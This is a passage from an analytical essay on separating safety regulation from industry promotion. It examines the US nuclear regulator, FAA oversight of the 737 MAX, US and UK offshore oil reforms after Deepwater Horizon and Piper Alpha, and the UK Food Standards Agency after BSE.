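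There is evidence that the NRC was a burdensome regulator. The first reactor at the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania got its construction permit in June 1970 and its operating licence six years later, while the second got its permit in May 1974 and its operating licence in August 1987. In 1994 consultants found that inspectors often demanded more than the rules required, and 41 per cent of the plant employees they surveyed reported retribution for refusing an NRC request. Several utilities paid for that study, but the NRC's own inspector general confirmed some of its findings.

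The timing of the slowdown is evidence against blaming it on the split. The president's comparison divides the years at 1978, but the NRC began work in January 1975, so its first years fall in the period the comparison treats as productive. Licensing had slowed even earlier, when the AEC still both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Between 1965 and 1970 its licensing and inspection workload rose by about 600 per cent while its regulatory staff grew by half. By 1970 a construction permit took more than 18 months on average according to Walker, and 37 months according to Longstreth and colleagues.

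Defenders of the NRC point to slower growth in electricity demand. American electricity use grew by about 7 per cent a year until the early 1970s, but by between 2 and 3 per cent a year in the decade after the oil embargo. Utilities no longer needed many of the plants they had planned, and eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978.

They also point to finance. American banks' prime lending rate passed 20 per cent in 1980, and a nuclear plant earns nothing until it opens. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion on construction in equal amounts at the end of each year and borrows all of it. By the time the plant opens, it also owes interest:

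| Construction time | Interest at 5% a year | Interest at 12% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | $0.13 billion | $0.35 billion |
| 13 years | $0.36 billion | $1.16 billion |

The longer construction time alone adds about $0.23 billion and the higher rate alone adds about $0.22 billion, but together they add more than $1 billion. A regulatory delay that utilities could have afforded in 1965 was therefore ruinous in 1981, so critics and defenders can both be right about the cost. Utilities also chose some of the delay themselves, since a company with falling demand has little reason to hurry.

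The attempted revival of the 2000s is a better test, because the NRC wanted to license reactors and had the money to do it. Its budget rose from $669 million in 2005 to more than $1 billion in 2010, and by then utilities had applied to build 28 reactors. The recession and cheap shale gas then removed most of the reason to build them. The NRC eventually licensed 14 of these, and utilities have completed two. A refusal to license cannot explain why the other twelve were not completed.

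Critics can reply that a regulator also raises costs through the designs it requires, even when it approves a plant. Longstreth and colleagues accept that new security requirements and regulatory practices made those projects more expensive and their schedules less certain. How much of the total this explains is still disputed. Strict regulation was probably one of several causes and did most damage when borrowing was expensive. This does not show that a combined agency would have built more, since licensing times were already growing under the AEC, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

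The NRC also answered to people who cared about growth. In 1998 Senator Pete Domenici threatened to cut its budget by a third unless it concentrated on the most serious risks. By 2000 the NRC had replaced its inspection system with one that graded problems by their importance to safety. Industry praised the new system, and so did a former director of the nuclear safety project at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group known for criticising the industry. Congress had corrected some of the bias of a safety-only regulator without making it promote nuclear power.

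### Whether separation lasts

Congress went further in 2024 with the ADVANCE Act, which passed with large majorities from both parties and required the NRC to ensure that its mission did not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy. In January 2025 the NRC adopted a new mission statement, under which it protects the public by "enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology. This falls short of a dual mandate, since the NRC does not fund reactors or have to meet a target for building them, but its mission now includes enabling deployment, as the AEC's did in 1954.

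President Donald Trump signed four nuclear orders on 23 May 2025 that called for ten large reactors under construction by 2030 and 300 gigawatts of new capacity by 2050, according to the National Law Review's *White House Publishes Executive Orders Aimed at Accelerating Nuclear Energy*. Under *Executive Order 14300*, the NRC must decide within 18 months whether a company may build and run a new reactor, and within a year whether an existing one may keep operating. The order also requires the agency to cut staff. By the time senators discussed the order that September, Trump had dismissed one of the NRC's commissioners, Christopher Hanson, and his government-efficiency team had placed staff at the agency.

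The order also gave the NRC 18 months to rewrite its regulations. According to a letter to the NRC on the website of the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), the revision involves 47 regulations, 27 separate rulemakings and 71 guidance documents. The deadline passed in November 2026 with much of the work unfinished. Murphy (2026) reported in *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027* that the NRC was getting closer to its 18-month target for approvals.

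The NRC finalised the first major change to its reactor rules under the order on 22 October 2026. Companies can now support a commercial application with test data from reactors that the Energy Department or the Department of War has authorised, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). They must still meet the NRC's requirements and identify any differences between the tested reactor and the proposed one that could affect safety. Reusing good data is sensible, but the regulator will now rely more on evidence from the projects of the Energy Department, which promotes nuclear power.

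Eight days later the NRC set deadlines for hearings at which the public can contest a licence. Most should now finish in about a year, and the simplest in about six months, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). Hearings will start before the NRC's staff finish their technical review. This saves time, but opponents may have to argue their case before seeing the staff's conclusions.

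In November the NRC narrowed the role of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which had objected to the Detroit breeder in 1956. The committee's reviews will focus on safety-significant issues and on "truly novel or noteworthy" technology, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The committee's current chairman supports the change, although it looks like a promoter silencing a critic. Its members proposed something similar in 1960, when they expected the staff to take over all reviews except those of "new and unique types". The change will be harmful only if the NRC treats a new hazard as a familiar one.

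A proposal from July 2026 could matter more. The NRC wants to replace the requirement that plants keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" with fixed thresholds. Scientists disagree about whether very low doses do any harm, so there is a serious case for the change. Senators asked the NRC in their letter to explain the evidence behind each revision and to say whether it had considered the revisions' combined effect on safety.

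The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, was harsher in its *2026 NTI Nuclear Security Index* (2026), concluding that the president's orders had "compromised the political independence and oversight authority" of the NRC, partly because the agency must now submit regulatory changes to the White House for approval. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told Murphy that there had been "no reduction in our independence" and that the NRC still made its own decisions. In June he had said, *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*, which Acharya (2026) used as a headline.

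The legal separation of 1974 has lasted more than fifty years, and the NRC remains outside the Energy Department. But the NRC became less independent in practice in 2025 and 2026, because a president with a growth target gained more control over its deadlines, staff and rules. It is unknown whether this has made American reactors less safe, since few of the new rules have been in force for long. Nieh has promised to take longer than 18 months if a safety question needs it. He will be in much the same position as Harold Vance in 1956 when an application first reaches that deadline with a serious question still open.

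## Case histories of separation: aviation, offshore oil and food

Congress created a new agency to separate nuclear regulation from promotion, but in aviation it only rewrote the existing agency's duties. Reforms in offshore oil and food changed more, including which minister was responsible for safety and what the regulator could publish.

### US aviation: new duties for the same agency

A 1958 law gave what is now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) the job of both promoting civil aviation and making it safe. On 11 May 1996 a ValuJet airliner caught fire and crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. It was carrying oxygen generators that a maintenance contractor had packed without safety caps, and the cargo hold they were in had no smoke detector or extinguisher. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, had urged the FAA in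 1988 to require such equipment, but the FAA had refused because of the cost. Soon after the crash the transportation secretary, Federico Peña, assured the public that ValuJet was a safe airline.

Peña then asked Congress to remove the FAA's duty to promote the industry, and Congress did so that October. The new law made safety and security the highest priorities and deleted the word "promoting", but still required the FAA to encourage civil aeronautics. The legislators who negotiated the final text said they wanted to address a public perception that the agency's safety and promotion duties conflicted, and did not intend to change its organisation or functions.

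The FAA remained close to the industry. In 2007 one of its supervisors let Southwest Airlines keep flying 46 aircraft that had missed required inspections for cracks. When Congress investigated, members criticised the FAA for treating airlines as its customers.

Its dependence on manufacturers was harder to change. The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to check designs on its behalf. For the Boeing 737 MAX, this worked as follows:

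1. Boeing divided the work into certification plans, each listing the safety rules that applied to part of the aircraft and how Boeing would show that it met them.
2. The FAA chose which plans to review itself and delegated the rest to a unit inside Boeing.
3. Engineers in that unit, whom Boeing selected and paid, decided whether their colleagues' designs met the rules.
4. An FAA office supervised the unit, and the FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017.

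The Boeing unit had about 1,500 members, and the FAA office that supervised it had about 45. The FAA at first delegated 28 of 87 plans to the unit, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

One of the new features was MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without pilot input. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development and let it act on a single sensor's reading, but did not make sure that the FAA's engineers understood the change. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

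An international panel of regulators later concluded that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to judge it properly. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 per cent of respondents in the Boeing unit reported potential "undue pressure". House committee investigators also found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own specialists. For example, the specialists wanted better protection for the MAX's rudder cable against fragments from a broken engine, but the managers accepted Boeing's argument that a redesign was impractical.

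The 1996 change to the FAA's mandate did not give it more engineers or another source of information about Boeing's designs. Congress also kept rewarding speed, and three weeks before the Lion Air crash it passed a law that pushed the FAA to delegate more. In 2019 the FAA's acting head estimated that ending delegation would take 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. A cheaper option was to keep the riskiest and newest features for the FAA's own engineers. Congress moved towards this in 2020, when it restricted the delegation of new safety-critical features and outlawed undue pressure on the manufacturer's checkers.

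That law focused on design, but the next failure was in manufacturing. In January 2024 a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted its bolts. FAA head Michael Whitaker admitted that the agency had been "too hands-off" and had audited paperwork when it should have inspected more.

The FAA's overall safety record is still very good. No crash of a US passenger airliner killed more than one person between February 2009 and January 2025. Better warning equipment and a system that lets pilots report mistakes without fear of punishment probably contributed more than the change of mandate. The FAA delegated work to manufacturers throughout that period, so delegation can coexist with a high level of safety, at least for familiar designs.

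### The space office that kept both duties

The Office of Commercial Space Transportation, which licenses private rocket launches, joined the FAA in 1995. Congress did not change the office's duties in 1996, so the office still had to promote the launch industry as well as protect the public from its risks.

In 2006 Congress's audit office found no evidence that promotional work under this arrangement, such as sponsoring an industry conference, had conflicted with safety, but it warned that conflicts could arise as the industry grew. By the end of 2024 no licensed launch had killed a member of the public. The FAA has also acted against its largest customer, proposing in September 2024 to fine SpaceX $633,009 for allegedly breaking its licence conditions.

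The record is less reassuring for people on board. In October 2014 the experimental spacecraft SpaceShipTwo broke up in flight, killing one of its pilots. Investigators found that the office had approved test flights even though the builder's hazard analysis did not meet the rules, and that its staff had felt pressure to approve permits quickly. Managers had also filtered out some of the staff's technical questions.

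A 2004 law largely bars the FAA from setting rules to protect people aboard commercial spacecraft, who fly at their own risk, and Congress has extended the ban until 2028. Congress openly chose to favour the industry's growth over stronger protection for passengers, and an office responsible only for safety would also have to follow that law.

The FAA's aviation side lost its promotional duty and still missed a fatal design flaw, so the wording of a regulator's mandate seems to matter less than whether the regulator can check what it approves. Comparing the FAA's oversight of rockets and aviation does not show that a dual mandate is harmless, however, because rockets usually fly over empty ocean and airliners carry millions of people.

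### US offshore oil: three jobs in one service

James Watt, the interior secretary, created the Minerals Management Service (MMS) in 1982 to lease the seabed to oil companies, collect the government's share of their revenue and police the safety of their rigs. On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers and began the largest oil spill in US history. A commission appointed by President Barack Obama blamed the blowout directly on mistakes by BP, Halliburton and Transocean, according to Rusch's *Deepwater Horizon Commission Issues Report*, but it also criticised the MMS. The MMS had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling", which conflicted with its safety duties, according to a passage quoted in Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*.

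Staffing figures support the commission's account. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) reports that the number of permitting and inspection staff fell by 36 per cent between 1983 and 2010, while offshore oil production rose by 185 per cent between 1982 and 2007. In the Gulf of Mexico, the service had about 55 inspectors for 3,000 facilities. The multitask model predicts this kind of neglect because revenue is easier to count than prevented blowouts.

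The interior secretary, Ken Salazar, announced a month after the explosion that he would split the service in three. The revenue office split off in October 2010. A year later the rest divided into the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, which sold leases, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, which enforced safety rules.

### Carrigan's objection

In *Reform in Real Time*, Carrigan doubts that conflicting missions explain much of the failure. He notes that Watt created the service because the Geological Survey had collected oil revenue so badly that a commission accused it of losing hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Watt therefore put finance specialists in Colorado in charge of revenue, while the leasing and safety staff worked together near the Gulf. The revenue and offshore groups had so little contact that they struggled even to share production data. Given that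 separation, it is hard to see how the revenue staff could have weakened inspections in Louisiana.

Before 2010 most critics of the service were still concerned about revenue, and they wanted it to be larger or more independent rather than split up. A 2008 scandal also involved the Colorado side, where revenue staff had accepted gifts from oil companies and two had had sexual relationships with industry contacts. Carrigan found no bill from the years before the spill that proposed breaking the service into its parts.

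He gives more weight to political demand for oil. In 1995 Congress waived royalties on many new deepwater leases, although the technology to drill there safely was not yet available. Between 1982 and 1995, Service staff testified at 22 congressional hearings that dealt substantially with regulation. In the next 14 years they testified at only one, which was mainly about drilling on land. Public opinion also shifted toward economic growth. In 1990 Americans preferred protecting the environment to growth by almost four to one, according to Gallup. By early 2010 growth led by 15 percentage points. The spill reversed this only briefly, and by March 2011 growth led by 18 points.

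On this account, the service regulated lightly because elected politicians and much of the public wanted more drilling. That would make light regulation a policy choice, although voters who favoured growth in a poll had not necessarily accepted too few inspectors. Few of them could have known about the shortage, since Congress had almost stopped asking about it.

Carrigan's argument casts more doubt on the supposed conflict between revenue and safety than on the one between leasing and safety. The leasing and safety staff shared offices, managers and much of their work, so pressure to sell leases could easily have reached the people who approved drilling. Political demand may also have acted through the combined structure, because a service expected to deliver lease sales has less reason to tell Congress that it needs more inspectors.

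### What the split changed

Carrigan also argues that the split changed daily work very little. The new leasing and safety bureaus kept the same computer system and shared a New Orleans office. Officials identified 49 points where the bureaus depended on each other and arranged for that work to continue. One senior official told Congress's auditors that staff could still "walk down the hall" to resolve problems.

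Some changes were more substantial. Walter Cruickshank, who worked for the offshore regulators for more than 40 years, said that a separate bureau automatically put a safety official in the department's regular leadership meetings (Northey and Stevenson 2026, *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge*). Before then, offshore safety had come up mainly after an accident. The number of inspectors in the Gulf rose from 55 to 92 by April 2015. But the government also increased the budget after the spill, and it could have hired those inspectors without splitting the service.

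The government also required oil companies to write plans for identifying and controlling hazards, which had been a voluntary industry practice. The service had discussed such plans with the industry since the early 1990s, but required them only after the disaster. As with nuclear power after Three Mile Island, it is difficult to separate the effects of the accident from those of the new structure.

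The U.S. Chemical Safety Board thought the split had not gone far enough. Like the old service's director, the safety bureau's director was three levels below the interior secretary, who remained responsible for leasing. The board wanted Congress to move offshore safety out of the department, as it had done with mine safety in 1977. But the board pointed out that the mine safety agency's budget fell by 15 per cent in real terms between 1979 and 2007, so moving an agency to another department does not guarantee its funding.

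Pressure to approve drilling resumed quickly. At an October 2011 hearing on the causes of the disaster, members of Congress told the regulator's director to speed up permits. This supports Carrigan's argument, because the safety staff faced the same pressure in their new organisation.

### The offshore split ends in 2026

On 10 July 2026 the interior secretary, Doug Burgum, ended the split between leasing and safety by merging the two bureaus into the Marine Minerals Administration. Only the revenue office remains separate. The Department of the Interior's order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, attributes the 2010 disaster to companies' operational failures rather than the old service's structure, and says the two bureaus duplicated management and computer systems. It leaves the safety rules adopted since 2010 in force.

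Both claims have some support. The commission blamed the companies first, and Carrigan's evidence suggests that the two bureaus had never been very separate. But a regulator exists to catch companies' failures, so it may share the blame for an accident that companies caused. According to the Office of Rep. Jared Huffman's *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (2026), the commission also found that combining leasing and safety produced "a confusion of goals" that made the old service more open to outside pressure. Two days before the merger, senior Democrats asked Congress's auditors to investigate it.

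The merger also coincides with fewer staff and more work. The two bureaus had about 1,500 employees under President Joe Biden and about 1,000 in April 2026. The Department of the Interior's *Marine Minerals Administration* (2026) proposes 874 for 2027. The new agency must expand oil leasing and start a seabed mining industry, and by November it had sold its first mining lease, according to The Maritime Executive's *Trump Administration Auctions Deep Sea Mining Areas at 20 Cents Per Acre* (2026).

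Having fewer staff does not necessarily weaken inspection. The number of offshore structures has fallen to nearly 1,300, and Burgum told Congress that he wanted more inspectors and fewer support staff. The treatment of the top offshore safety official in Alaska may be a better warning sign. In a 2025 public comment, he wrote that cuts had left his office "below sustainable levels", and the administration put him on leave after the press reported it. He worked for the separate safety bureau at the time, but this did not protect him.

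Cruickshank thinks safety can stay prominent in the merged agency if the agency's managers want it to. Burgum's order requires the agency's director to set clear lines of authority for safety enforcement and to report on the inspection programme within a year. The merger may change little if the inspectors keep their own chief and budget, but if the manager responsible for lease sales also controls the inspectors' time, the United States will have restored the arrangement the commission criticised.

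### UK offshore oil: the safety case

Britain's Department of Energy both licensed North Sea oil production and regulated its safety. On the night of 6 July 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha platform restarted a pump without knowing that a colleague had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas escaped and exploded. Pipelines from neighbouring platforms continued to feed the fire, and 167 people died.

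A department inspector had visited the month before and found no serious fault. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, thought such inspections were too superficial to show whether the platform was safe. In 1990 he recommended moving offshore safety to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, and the government did so in April 1991. Responsibility also passed from the energy secretary to the employment secretary. This went further than the American split, which left both jobs under one secretary.

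Cullen also changed what companies had to do. Under the old rules, an operator complied by fitting the equipment that the regulations listed. Regulations that took effect in 1993 instead required each operator to submit a *safety case*, a written argument that its installation was safe enough. The process has six steps:

1. The operator lists everything that could cause a major accident, such as a gas leak, a blowout or a collision with a ship.
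2. It estimates how likely each accident is and how many people it could kill.
3. It shows how it will prevent and contain these accidents, and that workers would have a refuge that lasts long enough for them to escape.
4. It shows that it has reduced the remaining risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable".
5. The HSE's specialists examine the case. The installation may not operate until they accept it.
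6. Inspectors check that the operator does what it promised, and the operator revises the case when the installation changes significantly.

The fourth step requires the operator to adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Suppose a new valve would halve the annual chance of an explosion from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. The explosion would kill 50 people, and the platform has 20 years left. The valve would prevent 50 × 0.0005 × 20 = 0.5 deaths on average. If the HSE valued preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit would be £1 million. The operator would probably have to install the valve if it cost £2 million, but not if it cost £30 million.

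The safety case fits level 3 on the scale of safety obligations because the operator must assess and manage risk, and level 4 because the HSE can keep an installation closed. It also makes the operator produce the evidence, which helps a regulator that knows less than the company. American operators must write safety plans too, but dangerous work can begin before their regulator has accepted them.

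A safety case is only useful if someone competent reads it, because a company could otherwise hide a weak argument in hundreds of pages. Britain paid more for that competence. In 2012 mid-level offshore specialists at the regulator earned between £67,213 and £77,499, compared with between £37,303 and £46,937 for onshore inspectors, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board. Recruits from industry trained for two years and could lose their jobs if they failed the assessments. The regulator also aimed to assign inspectors to different companies every two or three years so that they did not become too comfortable with one.

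Since 1999 operators have paid for the regulator's time by the hour, which could have made the regulator dependent on them. Consultants who studied the system found that inspectors issued more enforcement notices and brought more prosecutions after charging began. Serious accidents were too rare for the consultants to establish whether charging had affected safety.

The same difficulty affects any judgement of Cullen's reforms as a whole. The HSE's systematic record of gas and oil leaks starts in October 1992, because Cullen had recommended creating it, so there is no comparable figure from before the transfer. Offshore injury figures changed definition in 1996. The later figures rose and then partly fell back, and both were higher in 2010–11 than in 2008–09:

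| Measure, in areas the HSE regulates | 2008–09 | 2009–10 | 2010–11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major and significant leaks | 61 | 85 | 73 |
| Deaths and major injuries per 100,000 workers | 106 | 192 | 152 |

More than 100 such leaks had occurred each year around 2000, so leaks had fallen over the longer term despite the rise after 2008–09. The figures exclude helicopter accidents, one of which killed 16 people in April 2009.

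No accident on a British installation has come close to Piper Alpha's death toll since 1988, which is encouraging but not conclusive evidence that the reform worked. Piper Alpha happened 21 years after Britain began producing gas offshore. If the risk had stayed at one such disaster every 21 years, there would still have been about a 16 per cent chance of none in the next 38 years. Stronger evidence for the reform is that inspectors could afterwards refuse to let a platform operate if its owner had not shown how the crew would survive a fire.

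### UK food: advice that ministers could not hide

Until 2000 Britain's Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food was responsible for both the farming industry and much of food safety. In late 1986 government vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease in cattle. The ministry restricted information about it in the first half of 1987, partly because it was worried about exports. In 1990, as public alarm grew, the minister, John Gummer, tried to feed his young daughter a beefburger in front of the press. In March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably caused a new human disease, variant CJD, which has since killed 178 people in Britain.

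Lord Phillips's public inquiry into BSE concluded in 2000 that the government had not lied and that the ministry had no policy of favouring farmers over consumers. It found that officials had sincerely believed the risk to people was remote, but had been so anxious to prevent panic that they reassured the public too much. They had also been slow to put some precautions into practice.

The finding is evidence against deliberate capture within government. It is compatible with Kwak's idea of a shared outlook, since officials who work with an industry every day may find its reassurances easy to believe. It also shows why the right to publish matters, because if outsiders had seen the experts' doubts earlier, they could have challenged the ministry's judgement without having to prove bad faith.

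The Food Standards Agency opened in April 2000 with the main legal objective of protecting public health and consumers' other interests in food. It answers to Parliament through health ministers rather than the farming minister. Many of its first staff came from the old ministry, as happened at the US nuclear regulator. But the Food Standards Act 1999 let the agency publish its advice to ministers, and its board decided to meet in public, so a minister who rejects the advice cannot easily deny having received it.

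The agency used this freedom to recommend looser rules as well as stricter ones. In July 2003 its board publicly advised ministers to end the ban on eating beef from cattle more than 30 months old and to test those animals for BSE instead. Ministers did not accept this advice until December 2004. The case runs contrary to the common fear that a regulator responsible only for safety will never accept any risk.

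In 2008 the board of the UK's Food Standards Agency publicly recommended that food companies stop using six artificial colours by the end of 2009. Research the agency had funded linked mixtures of the colours to hyperactivity in children. The board asked for voluntary action because a ban would have needed European legislation. Campaigners had wanted it to act when the research came out in 2007.

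The agency also published test results for named supermarkets. In 2014 it began testing supermarket chickens for campylobacter, a common cause of food poisoning. It left the supermarkets' names out of the first results in August but included them in November, when 70 per cent of the chickens had tested positive. The share with the heaviest contamination fell from 19 per cent in the first year of tests to about 7 per cent two years later. Supermarkets and poultry firms had already started to improve their methods, so naming the supermarkets was probably only one cause.

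The old ministry's restrictions on animal feed, rather than the agency's work, were the main reason BSE cases in British cattle fell from more than 37,000 in 1992 to fewer than 1,500 in 2000. A ministry that promotes an industry can therefore impose effective rules on it, though in this case it did so after the disease had spread.

In 2010 ministers reversed part of the separation by returning responsibility for much of food labelling and composition in England to the department that also supports farming. In January 2013 Irish officials announced that they had found horse meat in beefburgers on sale in Britain and Ireland. Britain's public auditor found that the 2010 change had left local officials and businesses unsure who was responsible for what. Separating safety from promotion can cause confusion if it gives closely related tasks, such as checking whether meat is safe and whether it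 is really beef, to different bodies.

### What each reform changed

| Feature | US aviation, 1996 | US offshore oil, 2010–11 | US offshore oil, 2026 | UK offshore oil, 1991–93 | UK food, 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Promotion removed, encouragement kept | Safety separated from leasing and revenue | Leasing and safety recombined | Safety separated from licensing | Public health and consumers first |
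| Minister | Same | Same | Same | Energy to employment | Farming to health |
| Budget | No separate safety budget | Separate and larger | Combined, with cuts proposed | Moved to the HSE; hourly fees from 1999 | Separate |
| Staff | Same | Mostly the same, then more inspectors | Merged, with cuts proposed | Moved to the HSE, with better-paid specialists | Many from the old ministry |
| Information | Still largely from manufacturers | Compulsory company safety plans | Rules unchanged | Safety cases and a leak database | The agency's own surveys and research |
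| Publication rights | No new right | No new right | No new right | No new right to publish advice to ministers | Legal power to publish advice to ministers |
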